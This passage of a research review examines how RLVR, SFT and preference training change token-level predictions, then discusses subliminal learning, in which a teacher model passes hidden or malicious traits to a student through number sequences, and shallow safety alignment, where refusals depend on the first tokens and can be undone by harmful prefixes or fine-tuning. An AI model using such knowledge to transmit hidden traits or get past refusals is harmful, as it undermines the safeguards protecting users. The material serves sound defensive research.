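The difference between 14.7% and 18.4% is the best evidence that the trained model's particular choices matter, because the two cases differed only in the source of the token. In both, the software replaced a random draw with a fixed choice where the two models disagreed.

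The effect of the opening is less certain. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated runs, and starting with "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.6%. The influence that a reply's first words can have on the rest is particularly important for refusals.

Replacing these tokens also lengthened the solutions to an average of 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. With 4% of tokens replaced, about 250 tokens per solution came from the trained model.

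### Knowing when to reconsider

The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the base model 0.3 times. If the word itself caused the improvement, inserting it more often should help. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed rules for inserting it, none of which used the trained model during generation. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25%. Under that rule, all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong.

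The harm came at least partly from bad timing. A pause after a formula can interrupt a solution that was going well, whereas the trained model often wrote "Wait" where there was something to check. In one successful solution, it added up two groups, then paused to check that it had not counted anything twice.

This fits another account of what reasoning models learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) found that training mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step. The base model can already do these things, but it doesn't do them at the right moments.

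The failed rules provide only indirect support. Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test. It would keep "Wait" and similar words where the trained model wrote them, drop its other replacements, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts such words equally often. Most of the replacements were ordinary words, so placing words like "Wait" well might explain only a small part of the improvement.

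### Letting the base model ask for help

In the experiments described so far, the trained model had to read every prefix to find where to replace tokens. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the base model's uncertainty to choose these positions. Whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold of 30% or 40%, a fine-tuned model writes the next word, and the base model continues from there.

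They chose this rule because base models are often uncertain where fine-tuning has changed the prediction. In one comparison of Llama-2-70b with its chat version, the base model's top probability was below 50% at only 11% of positions. Those positions included more than 80% of the ones where the chat model's choice was outside the base model's top three tokens.

The helper also had 7 to 14 times fewer parameters than the base model. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

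| Model family | Large base model | Small fine-tuned model | Both together | Large fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70 and 7 billion) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27 and 2 billion) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7 and 1 billion) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small fine-tuned model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens. With Gemma-2 it supplied about 5%, and the combination closed 93% of the gap between the large base model and its fine-tuned version. That figure overstates the improvement, because the base model often failed to give a usable answer. It scored 7.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. The combination scored 14.6 points higher than the small fine-tuned model alone, out of a possible gain of 18.7.

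Even so, the results are good evidence that the helper's inserted words don't supply the solution. If they did, a more capable helper should have made a clear difference, but a larger helper improved performance hardly any further, while a larger base model improved it a lot. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and the small fine-tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The inserted words were mostly openings, list numbers and transitions, such as "So, let's", which led the base model to work through a problem before answering.

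A fixed prompt can replace some of these words. Lin and colleagues gave base models general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant, and the models then handled open-ended requests as well as or better than some fine-tuned models. When Fei and colleagues repeated this with their own models, the prompt did about as well as nudging on such requests but scored 10 to 25 points lower on the 11 tests. An assistant's style is apparently enough for a good conversational answer, but problems with a single correct answer benefit from help at particular points.

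These models had learned to follow instructions, and the tests did not require long chains of reasoning. Fei and colleagues leave open whether their method would work as well for fine-tuning that improves mathematics or programming. The experiments with RLVR partly address this question, but in those experiments the trained model was as large as the base model and also determined where to intervene.

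### Could the rare changes be the essential ones?

The Qwen team describes RLVR as choosing among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. But the team also reports that DAPO promoted very unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL did and improved accuracy more, so these rare promotions may be essential to the improvement.

Tokens that the base model was very unlikely to choose are rare as a share of positions, but a single solution can contain many of them. In the forward experiment on the 2024 AIME, the DAPO version chose the token at about 410 positions per solution. If 5% of those choices had a probability below 1% in the base model, as in the earlier measurement, a solution would contain about 20 of them. The base model would hardly ever write all 20 by itself, but it might still reach the same answer through a different sequence of tokens.

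Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 solutions to each of their 120 problems. With one attempt, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.3% of the problems and the trained model solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of them at least once and the trained model 61.4%. The base model could therefore solve most of the problems that the trained model could, but less often. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, because AIME answers are limited to 1,000 numbers.

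A more direct test would repeat cross-sampling but block every token to which the base model gives a probability below 1%. If accuracy still rose to the trained model's level, those tokens would not be essential. Neither team appears to have run this test.

Another possibility is that RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, making its likelier solutions even more likely. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescales the results. On MATH-500, this recovered only 18% to 27% of RLVR's improvement. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and more solutions ended without an answer. Power sampling can only approximate the intended distribution, so a better approximation might recover more, but these results give little support to the idea that sharpening alone explains the improvement.

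It is still unknown whether a few changed tokens explain the effect of SFT. The Qwen team did not report cross-sampling with its SFT version, where the changes were spread through the whole text. Replacing tokens at every changed position would mean replacing much more of the text, and a few replacements might achieve little. The success of nudging is evidence that a small share of tokens can be enough for instruction-following models, most of which have been through SFT, but it does not show that the same is true of a model that has learned long reasoning from another model's solutions.

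### The effect of the remaining tokens

Even with RLVR, the replaced tokens do not explain everything that training changes. To compare how varied the solutions were, Zhang and colleagues counted the different openings (the first 300 characters) among 16 solutions to the same problem. The average was 15.6 for the base model, 3.2 for the trained model, and 9.7 for the mixed method, which took 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

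Much of the lost variety must come from positions where both models have the same top token, meaning the one with the highest probability. At those positions, the mixed method samples from the base model's probabilities, while the trained model samples from its own, which can give that token a higher probability. Where the top tokens differ, the mixed method is less random than the trained model because it always picks the trained model's top token.

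This matters in practice when a model gets many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The size of the difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points. With a single attempt, the two differed by less than one point.

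## Why does training move the decision points more than the rest?

RLVR hardly changes the next-token probabilities at most positions, and at most of those positions the base model was already nearly certain of the next token. The softmax function partly explains this, because the same change in a logit can reverse a close choice between tokens but has little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability.

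### How a logit moves a probability

Suppose a token has the logit $z$ and the probability $p$, and all the other logits stay the same. The rate at which the probability changes with the logit is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

A token's probability *p* changes with its logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the token's odds by *e*, or about 2.72. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.72 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to 73%. Odds of 999 to 1 become about 2,716 to 1, so the probability rises only from 99.9% to 99.96%.

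Training can also reverse a close choice more easily than a lopsided one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second becomes as likely as the first once its logit rises by 0.41 relative to the first's, which a few steps of training can easily achieve. If the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%, the logit has to rise by 6.9, which a few steps will rarely achieve.

The KL divergence between the old and new predictions follows the same pattern. If training raises a token's logit by 0.5, the divergence is 0.031 nats when the token's probability was 50% and about 0.0001 nats when it was 99.9%, nearly 300 times less. A method that raised one token's logit by the same amount at every position would therefore seem to target the uncertain ones. RLVR mostly changes uncertain choices, but that alone doesn't show that it favors the ones that matter.

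### What SFT and RLVR push on

The two methods also push the logits by different amounts. In SFT, the push depends on how surprising the training text is to the model. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the gradient in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*. If the model gives the next token in the training text a probability of $p$, SFT pushes that token's logit up with a strength of $1-p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to its own probability. A training token the model gave 99% gets a push of 0.01, and one it gave 1% gets a push of 0.99.

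If the same position came up many times and a given token followed in a share $q$ of the cases, the average push on that token would be $q-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The average push reaches zero when $p$ equals $q$. A text by another author will often contain tokens the model considered very unlikely, even where it was almost certain of a different token. SFT on such a text pushes hard at those positions too, so the changes are not limited to the decision points.

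In practice most long prefixes occur only once in a dataset, which makes $q$ either 0 or 1. SFT then pushes the model towards certainty about whichever token the author happened to use, even when the choice was between synonyms. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this loss of flexibility is one reason SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

RLVR trains on tokens that the model sampled itself. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each question. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage pushes the tokens' probabilities up in the same way as SFT, and a negative one pushes them down.

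The average effect on a choice between two tokens has a simple form. Let the first token have the probability $p$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the success rates after the first and second token. If we leave out the rescaling by the standard deviation, the average push on the first token's logit relative to its starting value is

$$p\,(1-p)\,s_1-(1-p)\,p\,s_2 = p(1-p)(s_1-s_2)$$

The first term comes from attempts that contain the first token, and the second term comes from attempts that contain the other token. Subtracting the group's average reward changes the noise but not this result. The examples in the table are invented.

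| Choice between two tokens | Success rates | $p(1-p)$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50, synonyms | Equal | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30–70, two methods | 90% and 20% | 0.21 | 0.147 |
| 95–5, right and wrong step | 90% and 10% | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| 99.9–0.1, right and wrong step | 90% and 10% | 0.001 | 0.0008 |

On average, RLVR pushes a token's probability strongly only where the model could plausibly pick either of two tokens and they lead to different results, so it changes forks more than choices between synonyms. This difference emerges only over many samples, because each update pushes every word in a correct solution, including those that don't affect the result. The pushes on those words cancel out over time because the same words appear about equally often in wrong solutions.

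Training changes the logit, and the slope $p(1-p)$ applies a second time when softmax converts the logit into a probability. In a simple gradient step, the probability in the second row of the table would therefore change almost 40,000 times as much as the one in the last row.

The formula also suggests that the source of the training texts matters more than the name of the method. If SFT used only the model's own correct solutions, its average push would be the same expression divided by the overall success rate. The source of the solutions may therefore explain why the Qwen team found broad changes after SFT on another model's solutions.

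### Where the formula stops working

The calculation treats each position as if it had its own adjustable logits. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes "however" more likely at one position also affects similar positions. Saini, Tang and colleagues point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that a token can be affected in this way even if the training objective gives it no weight.

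Repeated updates can also overturn a confident prediction. GRPO and DAPO stop pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a certain factor since the model sampled the current batch. Wang and colleagues used DAPO with a factor of 1.28. That limit hardly affects a token at 90%, but it stops the push on a 1% token at 1.28%. Even so, about 25 rounds at the limit would take a token from 0.1% to nearly 50%, as long as the model sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it, and RLVR runs can last more than a thousand steps.

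Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-14B-Base through 1,360 steps of DAPO and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy before and after. About 87% of the positions were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy also changed most where it had been high at the start. Both results fit the general picture, but the entropy at those positions surprisingly tended to rise. It would more often fall if training simply settled open choices in favour of the better token. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the raised limit, which lets more of the unlikely tokens gain probability.

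### Training on the most uncertain fifth

If the useful training updates fall mainly on uncertain tokens, a model should learn about as well from those tokens alone. Wang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 base models. The models wrote complete solutions, and the reward depended on the final answer as usual. In each batch, they kept the gradient for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and set it to zero for the rest. The other tokens still served as context, but the model did not learn from them directly.

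The table compares this with training on all tokens. The scores are average accuracies over 16 attempts per problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all / top 20% | AIME 2025, all / top 20% | Six benchmarks, all / top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 34.6 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 53.7 / 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 / 50.4 | 38.1 / 42.9 | 61.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 / 63.5 | 45.6 / 56.7 | 66.6 / 70.7 |

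For the smallest model, training on a fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, training on a fifth was better by 7.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 on the 2025 AIME, although 11 points is only about three problems. On MATH500, where the model already scored 94%, the difference was half a point. Training on only the selected tokens also gave this model better results on programming problems, which were not part of the training.

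When Qwen3-8B trained on only the other 80% of tokens, its scores were far lower, as the formula predicts. About half of all tokens have an entropy close to zero and contribute almost no gradient, so the 80% contain much less of the learning signal than their number suggests. The result does not show that each token in the top 20% is a fork, since a choice between synonyms also has high entropy.

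It is harder to explain why leaving out the other tokens works better than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues believe it helps the model explore. Overall entropy stayed higher when they kept 20% of tokens than when they kept 10%, 50% or all of them. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares six training objectives and finds that failed solutions have higher entropy than successful ones, so a high average can reflect confusion as well as useful variety. Leaving out tokens also made the solutions longer, about 7,200 tokens instead of 5,800 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

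The evidence outside the Qwen family was weak. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate 10,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B before reinforcement learning. Training on only the selected tokens again worked better than training on all tokens, but both scores were so low that they call the result less convincing.

### Random tokens as a control

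Testing whether the selection matters requires comparing it with a random selection of the same size. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Entropy Is Not Enough*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can also read images, on text-only mathematics, repeated each training run three times, and measured average accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

| Share of tokens kept | Highest entropy | Random |
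|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| 40% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Training on the top 20% of tokens clearly worked better than training on random tokens, but its advantage over training on all tokens is unclear because the scores overlap. The three runs with the top 20% scored between 20.0% and 22.5%, and the runs with all tokens scored between 19.4% and 20.6%.

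Random tokens did much better in another experiment. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a random half of the tokens in each solution. They doubled the weight of each token they kept, so that the average gradient equaled that of full training. Over five runs, random-half and full training both averaged 76.8% on MATH500. On the 2024 AIME they averaged 24.5% and 25.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Training on only the first half of each solution reduced the scores to 63.3% on MATH500 and 19.0% on AIME, so the later tokens contain something the model needs to learn from.

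A model can therefore match full training on a subset of tokens chosen without regard to forks, so the equal performance of Qwen3-8B in Wang and colleagues' experiment is, on its own, weak evidence about which tokens matter. The failure of training on low-entropy tokens and Jin and colleagues' comparison with random tokens are better evidence. But random selection did surprisingly badly in that comparison. Keeping a random 80% of tokens lowered performance by 2.6 points, while Sang and colleagues lost almost nothing with 50%. The models and training recipes differ, and neither study explains the gap.

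The advantage of training on uncertain tokens nearly disappeared when Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of model to reason about images. Average accuracy on five tests was 56.2% with the top 20% of tokens by entropy, 56.0% with a random 20% and 56.5% with all tokens. Differences this small hardly distinguish one selection from another. One plausible reason for the weaker effect is that entropy misses many of the tokens that depend on the image. When Jin and colleagues added noise to the image, the top 20% by entropy included only 59% of the tokens whose predictions changed most. A clear image can make the model certain of a token that the rest of the solution depends on, such as the size of an angle. When they selected tokens by both entropy and sensitivity to the image, the average over seven tests was 58.8%, compared with 57.1% for all tokens.

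Training can also select tokens by their own probability instead of the position's entropy. The two are usually correlated, according to *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026), but too much emphasis on improbable tokens can make the gradients erratic and training unstable.

### Selecting tokens by their effect

Critical Token Fine-Tuning, the method that Ruan and colleagues propose, tests whether changing a token changes the answer and then uses the result for SFT:

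1. The model solves problems from GSM8K by greedy decoding, and the software keeps the correct solutions.
2. At each position, it replaces the token with the model's second choice and lets the model finish the solution greedily. It does the same with the third choice.
3. If both new solutions end in a wrong answer, the original token counts as critical.
4. The model trains on its own solutions, but only the critical tokens contribute to the loss.

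Sampling one or two continuations per token takes much less compute than sampling 64, as Lin, Liang and colleagues did. Usually fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. The table gives the average accuracy on 11 mathematics benchmarks. The version trained on high-entropy tokens used as many tokens as the one trained on critical tokens.

| Model | Before | SFT on all tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
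|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens gave the best average for all five models, while training on high-entropy tokens was worse than ordinary SFT for three of them. This is the most direct evidence that a token's effect on the answer contains useful information that its entropy does not. The Llama model beat SFT by only half a point on average and did slightly worse on GSM8K itself.

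Some of the selected tokens are not real forks. The test sets no minimum probability for replacements, so it can replace an obvious digit with one the model would almost never write. The original digit then counts as critical, but SFT pushes it with a strength of only $1-p$, which is close to zero. SFT therefore mainly trains tokens that are both critical and uncertain. Some tokens will also be mislabeled by chance, because a single greedy continuation decides each label.

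The models had written all the training solutions themselves, so the solutions taught them no mathematics they could not already do. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the much harder MATH benchmark rose from 39.6 to 59.8 after training on school problems. It probably learned to use its existing abilities more reliably. Models trained on critical tokens also kept more variety in their answers than those trained by SFT, and they improved more in later reinforcement learning.

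### Token selection in preference training

For Phi-4, Microsoft reduced the preference pairs in DPO to single pivotal tokens. Other researchers keep the whole answers but leave some tokens out of the comparison.

In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how much each token contributes to the gradient in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A few tokens had very large gradients and most had small ones. Less probable tokens tended to have larger gradients, as the factor $1-p$ predicts. Their method trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for the answer. If the model writes "22" as two separate digits, for instance, the first may be uncertain enough to be trained on, while the second is predictable and skipped. They report better results than training on all tokens equally on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended requests, and a smaller KL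 divergence from the starting model for the same quality.

Saini and colleagues instead leave out the most frequent tokens, such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, which make up much of both the preferred and the rejected answer. To check whether these tokens help show which answer people preferred, they deleted words from pairs of answers and had a separate model judge which answer was better. The model agreed with the human choice 67.8% of the time when it saw the complete answers, 61.4% when it saw only the less frequent tokens, and 51.7% when it saw only the frequent ones, which is close to chance. DPO without the frequent tokens raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.7% to 52.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 52.1% to 53.4% on Arena-Hard.

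The list of tokens to leave out includes both "the" and "that", but one of the single-token preferences Microsoft used to train Phi-4 was for "the" over "that" after "Given". These findings are compatible because deleting words from a finished answer tests what they add for a reader, but doesn't show how they affected what the model wrote next. A conversational answer may also depend less on such word choices than the solution to a physics problem does.

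### Hidden traits in number sequences

In each of these methods, the training text has an obvious connection to what the model is supposed to learn. Cloud and colleagues described an exception in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and had it continue random number sequences. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers. They then used SFT to train a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences, starting from the same base model. The student named the owl more often than before when asked about its favourite animal. The same procedure can transfer harmful behaviour.

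Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trace the effect to divergence tokens. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes these as rare positions where teachers with different biases would continue the same sequence differently. A fondness for owls probably changes the logits of digits only slightly, so it should change the teacher's first choice, and create a divergence token, mainly where two digits are nearly tied.

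The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens out of the student's loss. The student still read the complete sequences, but training did not push it to predict those tokens. This removed most of the transfer, so the tokens are largely necessary for it. Because the experiment changed the training directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

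*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sequences instead of single tokens. The score is the difference in log-probability between the biased instruction and neutral ones, so it is higher for sequences that are likelier under the biased instruction. For sequences from the biased teacher, the average score is a KL divergence and therefore cannot be negative, although individual sequences can score below zero.

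Training on a single sequence does very little. Liu and colleagues measured how far one training step on a sequence moved the student towards the trait, and found a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 with the sequence's score. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups would raise the correlation anyway by removing noise, but the result fits the idea that many small effects in the same direction add up.

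None of this explains why learning to predict certain digits would change what a model says about animals. One proposal is that the probabilities of "owl" and of certain numbers are linked inside the model, so raising one raises the other. Another is that the student learns an internal adjustment that imitates the teacher's instruction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the signal is spread over many of the values in a model's hidden states, since a student that matched only a random selection of them still acquired much of the trait. This is consistent with the finding about divergence tokens, because the signal can enter through a few positions in the text and still affect the network broadly.

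Whether a trait transfers depends on the training method as well as the tokens. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With a rank-1 adapter, which allows each weight matrix to change in only one direction, it did so 87% of the time. Penalties that kept the weights close to their original values also increased transfer, as did using more distinct sequences. Full fine-tuning can still transfer a trait with enough data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained transfer without an adapter, by altering the teacher's hidden states instead of giving it an instruction.

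Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions. A student that can change freely may be able to learn the unusual digits one by one, but a student limited to a few kinds of change may have to use one adjustment that fits them all, possibly a general liking for cats. If so, the shared weights carry the trait from the numbers to the rest of the model's behaviour.

In these experiments, keeping the fine-tuned model close to its starting point, a common precaution against unwanted side effects, made the side effect stronger. Liu and colleagues got better results by estimating the direction in which the trait moves the model's predictions and penalising movement along that direction only. In their test with a malicious teacher, the student's share of malicious answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

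## Does safety training reach beyond the first tokens of a reply?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the first few words of a reply usually determine whether it refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

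These opening words act as a fork even in a model without safety training. Qi and colleagues made two base models start their replies with a refusal, then let them continue. The table shows how many of the finished replies were harmful.

| Opening words | Llama-2-7B (base) | Gemma-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

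People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to comply with the request, and a model can learn this from pretraining alone. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely.

### Comparing the models position by position

To see whether safety training reaches beyond the first tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers that another model had written to the same 330 requests. At each token position, they calculated the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the base model's.

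For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had begun, the two models predicted its continuation similarly. A safeguard that depends on the first few tokens therefore offers only weak protection if a reply gets past them to harmful content.

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. They measured this in two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, that answer without a chain of reasoning. RLVR also changes predictions most near the start of a text, on average, but large changes can occur anywhere in a solution.

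### Why training changes the opening most

This is partly because training hardly ever puts a model partway through a harmful answer. No person writing SFT examples would write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, its replies almost never contain harmful continuations, so there is little to penalise.

Differences that follow rare prefixes also add little to the KL divergence over whole texts, which weights each prefix by how often the model writes it. Suppose a chat model starts a harmful answer in one run out of 1,000. Even if its later predictions in that run differed from the base model's by a total of 5 nats, this would add only 0.005 nats to the average.

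Within a refusal, there is also little left to learn after the opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove this for an idealised case. If the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights is smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the square root is about 0.014, so the start of training would barely change these predictions.

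Real models are less certain about the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, but only to about 50%. Much of the remaining uncertainty is probably about wording, since a refusal can continue in many equivalent ways. Still, at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is too loose to guarantee anything, and SFT pushes up the logit of a token with 50% probability at half the maximum strength. The theory therefore explains why the opening changes most, but it doesn't predict the size of the difference.

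*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. But this would apply to every kind of text, and SFT on long mathematical solutions changed predictions throughout the solutions, so the predictability of refusals is probably an important part of the explanation.

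### Training a model to turn back

A developer can add examples of a model abandoning a harmful answer if its training lacks them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal directly followed the request in half of the training cases and followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest. In those, the model learned to predict only the refusal. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with answers it had generated before this fine-tuning.

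As intended, the training made the model diverge more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. When a reply already contained 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the model finished it safely in at least 95% of tests. The model did slightly worse on a test of general requests, where its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The effect weakens deeper into a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, well beyond the range of its training examples, the model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The ordinary version almost never did, so the training carried over to greater depths, though not reliably.

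Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions also undid most of the effect of recovery training, reducing the refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training conflict, because ordinary instructions train the model to continue smoothly, while recovery examples train it to break off abruptly.

Their test is stricter in one respect than the original, in which Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the reply was harmful. The later test looked for typical refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that drifted to a harmless subject without refusing would fail.

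Lyu and colleagues propose a more demanding version of recovery training. It takes several random positions in a reply, selects the one where the current model is most likely to continue unsafely, and trains the model to return to a refusal from there.

### Holding the first tokens in place

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a new task, and this can weaken refusals even if the training data are harmless. If safety depends mainly on the opening, protecting the opening should prevent much of the damage. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that multiplies the usual SFT gradient at position $t$ by

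$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta_t g_t}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the amount by which fine-tuning has already raised the log-probability of the training token, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint. At the start $g_t$ is zero and $w_t$ is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the original chat model, $w_t$ shrinks and training raises the token's probability less strongly.

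The paper sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token 20 times as likely, it keeps pushing that token's probability up at 37% of the normal strength in the first position, 0.5% in the next four and 85% after that. The model can therefore learn the new task almost freely after the fifth token.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe replies to 98.5% of the harmful requests.

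| Training task | Safe replies, ordinary SFT | Safe replies, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 76.6% | 96.8% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 84.6% | 96.8% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7% | 98.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly through the first tokens. With the constraint, the model kept nearly all of its safety on these tasks and learned them almost as well. In mathematics, the constraint lowered performance by 4.3 points, and ordinary fine-tuning had done less damage to safety. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost hardly any safety in ordinary fine-tuning on the three tasks, so its results are weak evidence about the method.

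The constraint worked less well on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K problems mixed with harmful examples. Ordinary SFT raised the model's accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%, but with the constraint its accuracy was 56.0%. A strong limit on the first five tokens may prevent a model from learning a new way to start its solutions.

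### Protecting fifty tokens

Wang and colleagues protect particular tokens wherever they occur in a reply, instead of protecting the first few positions. To choose these tokens, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and compared its predictions with those of its base model. They averaged the difference in each vocabulary token's probability over all positions and answers, then selected the 50 tokens with the largest increases as safety tokens. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

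They then changed the logits of these safety tokens in the base model. Adding 5 to each logit at every step raised the share of safe replies from 66.5% to 99.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens left it at 65%. Blocking the safety tokens lowered the share to 58.5%. This smaller effect suggests that a model can also avoid harmful answers with other words. The first result may exaggerate the tokens' importance, because adding 5 multiplies a token's odds against the unboosted tokens by about 148. A garbled reply would also count as safe.

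Their method, PACT, adds a penalty to fine-tuning whenever the model's relative preferences among the 50 tokens differ from those of the original chat model. The penalty gives the most weight to the tokens that safety training promoted most. Fine-tuning can still freely change the probabilities of all other tokens.

The original model is an imperfect guide when the training text is harmful, because a harmful prefix makes it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes the model's prediction with a second one that the model makes without the user's request. PACT sets the mixture according to how widely the probabilities spread over the safety tokens, and gives the second prediction less weight later in the reply.

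The next table shows what each part contributed when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles. One training example in ten was harmful. Each row adds one part to the row above. The figures are the shares of safe replies to three sets of harmful requests.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all tokens | 63% | 65% | 27% |
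| Only on the 50 safety tokens | 74% | 72% | 31% |
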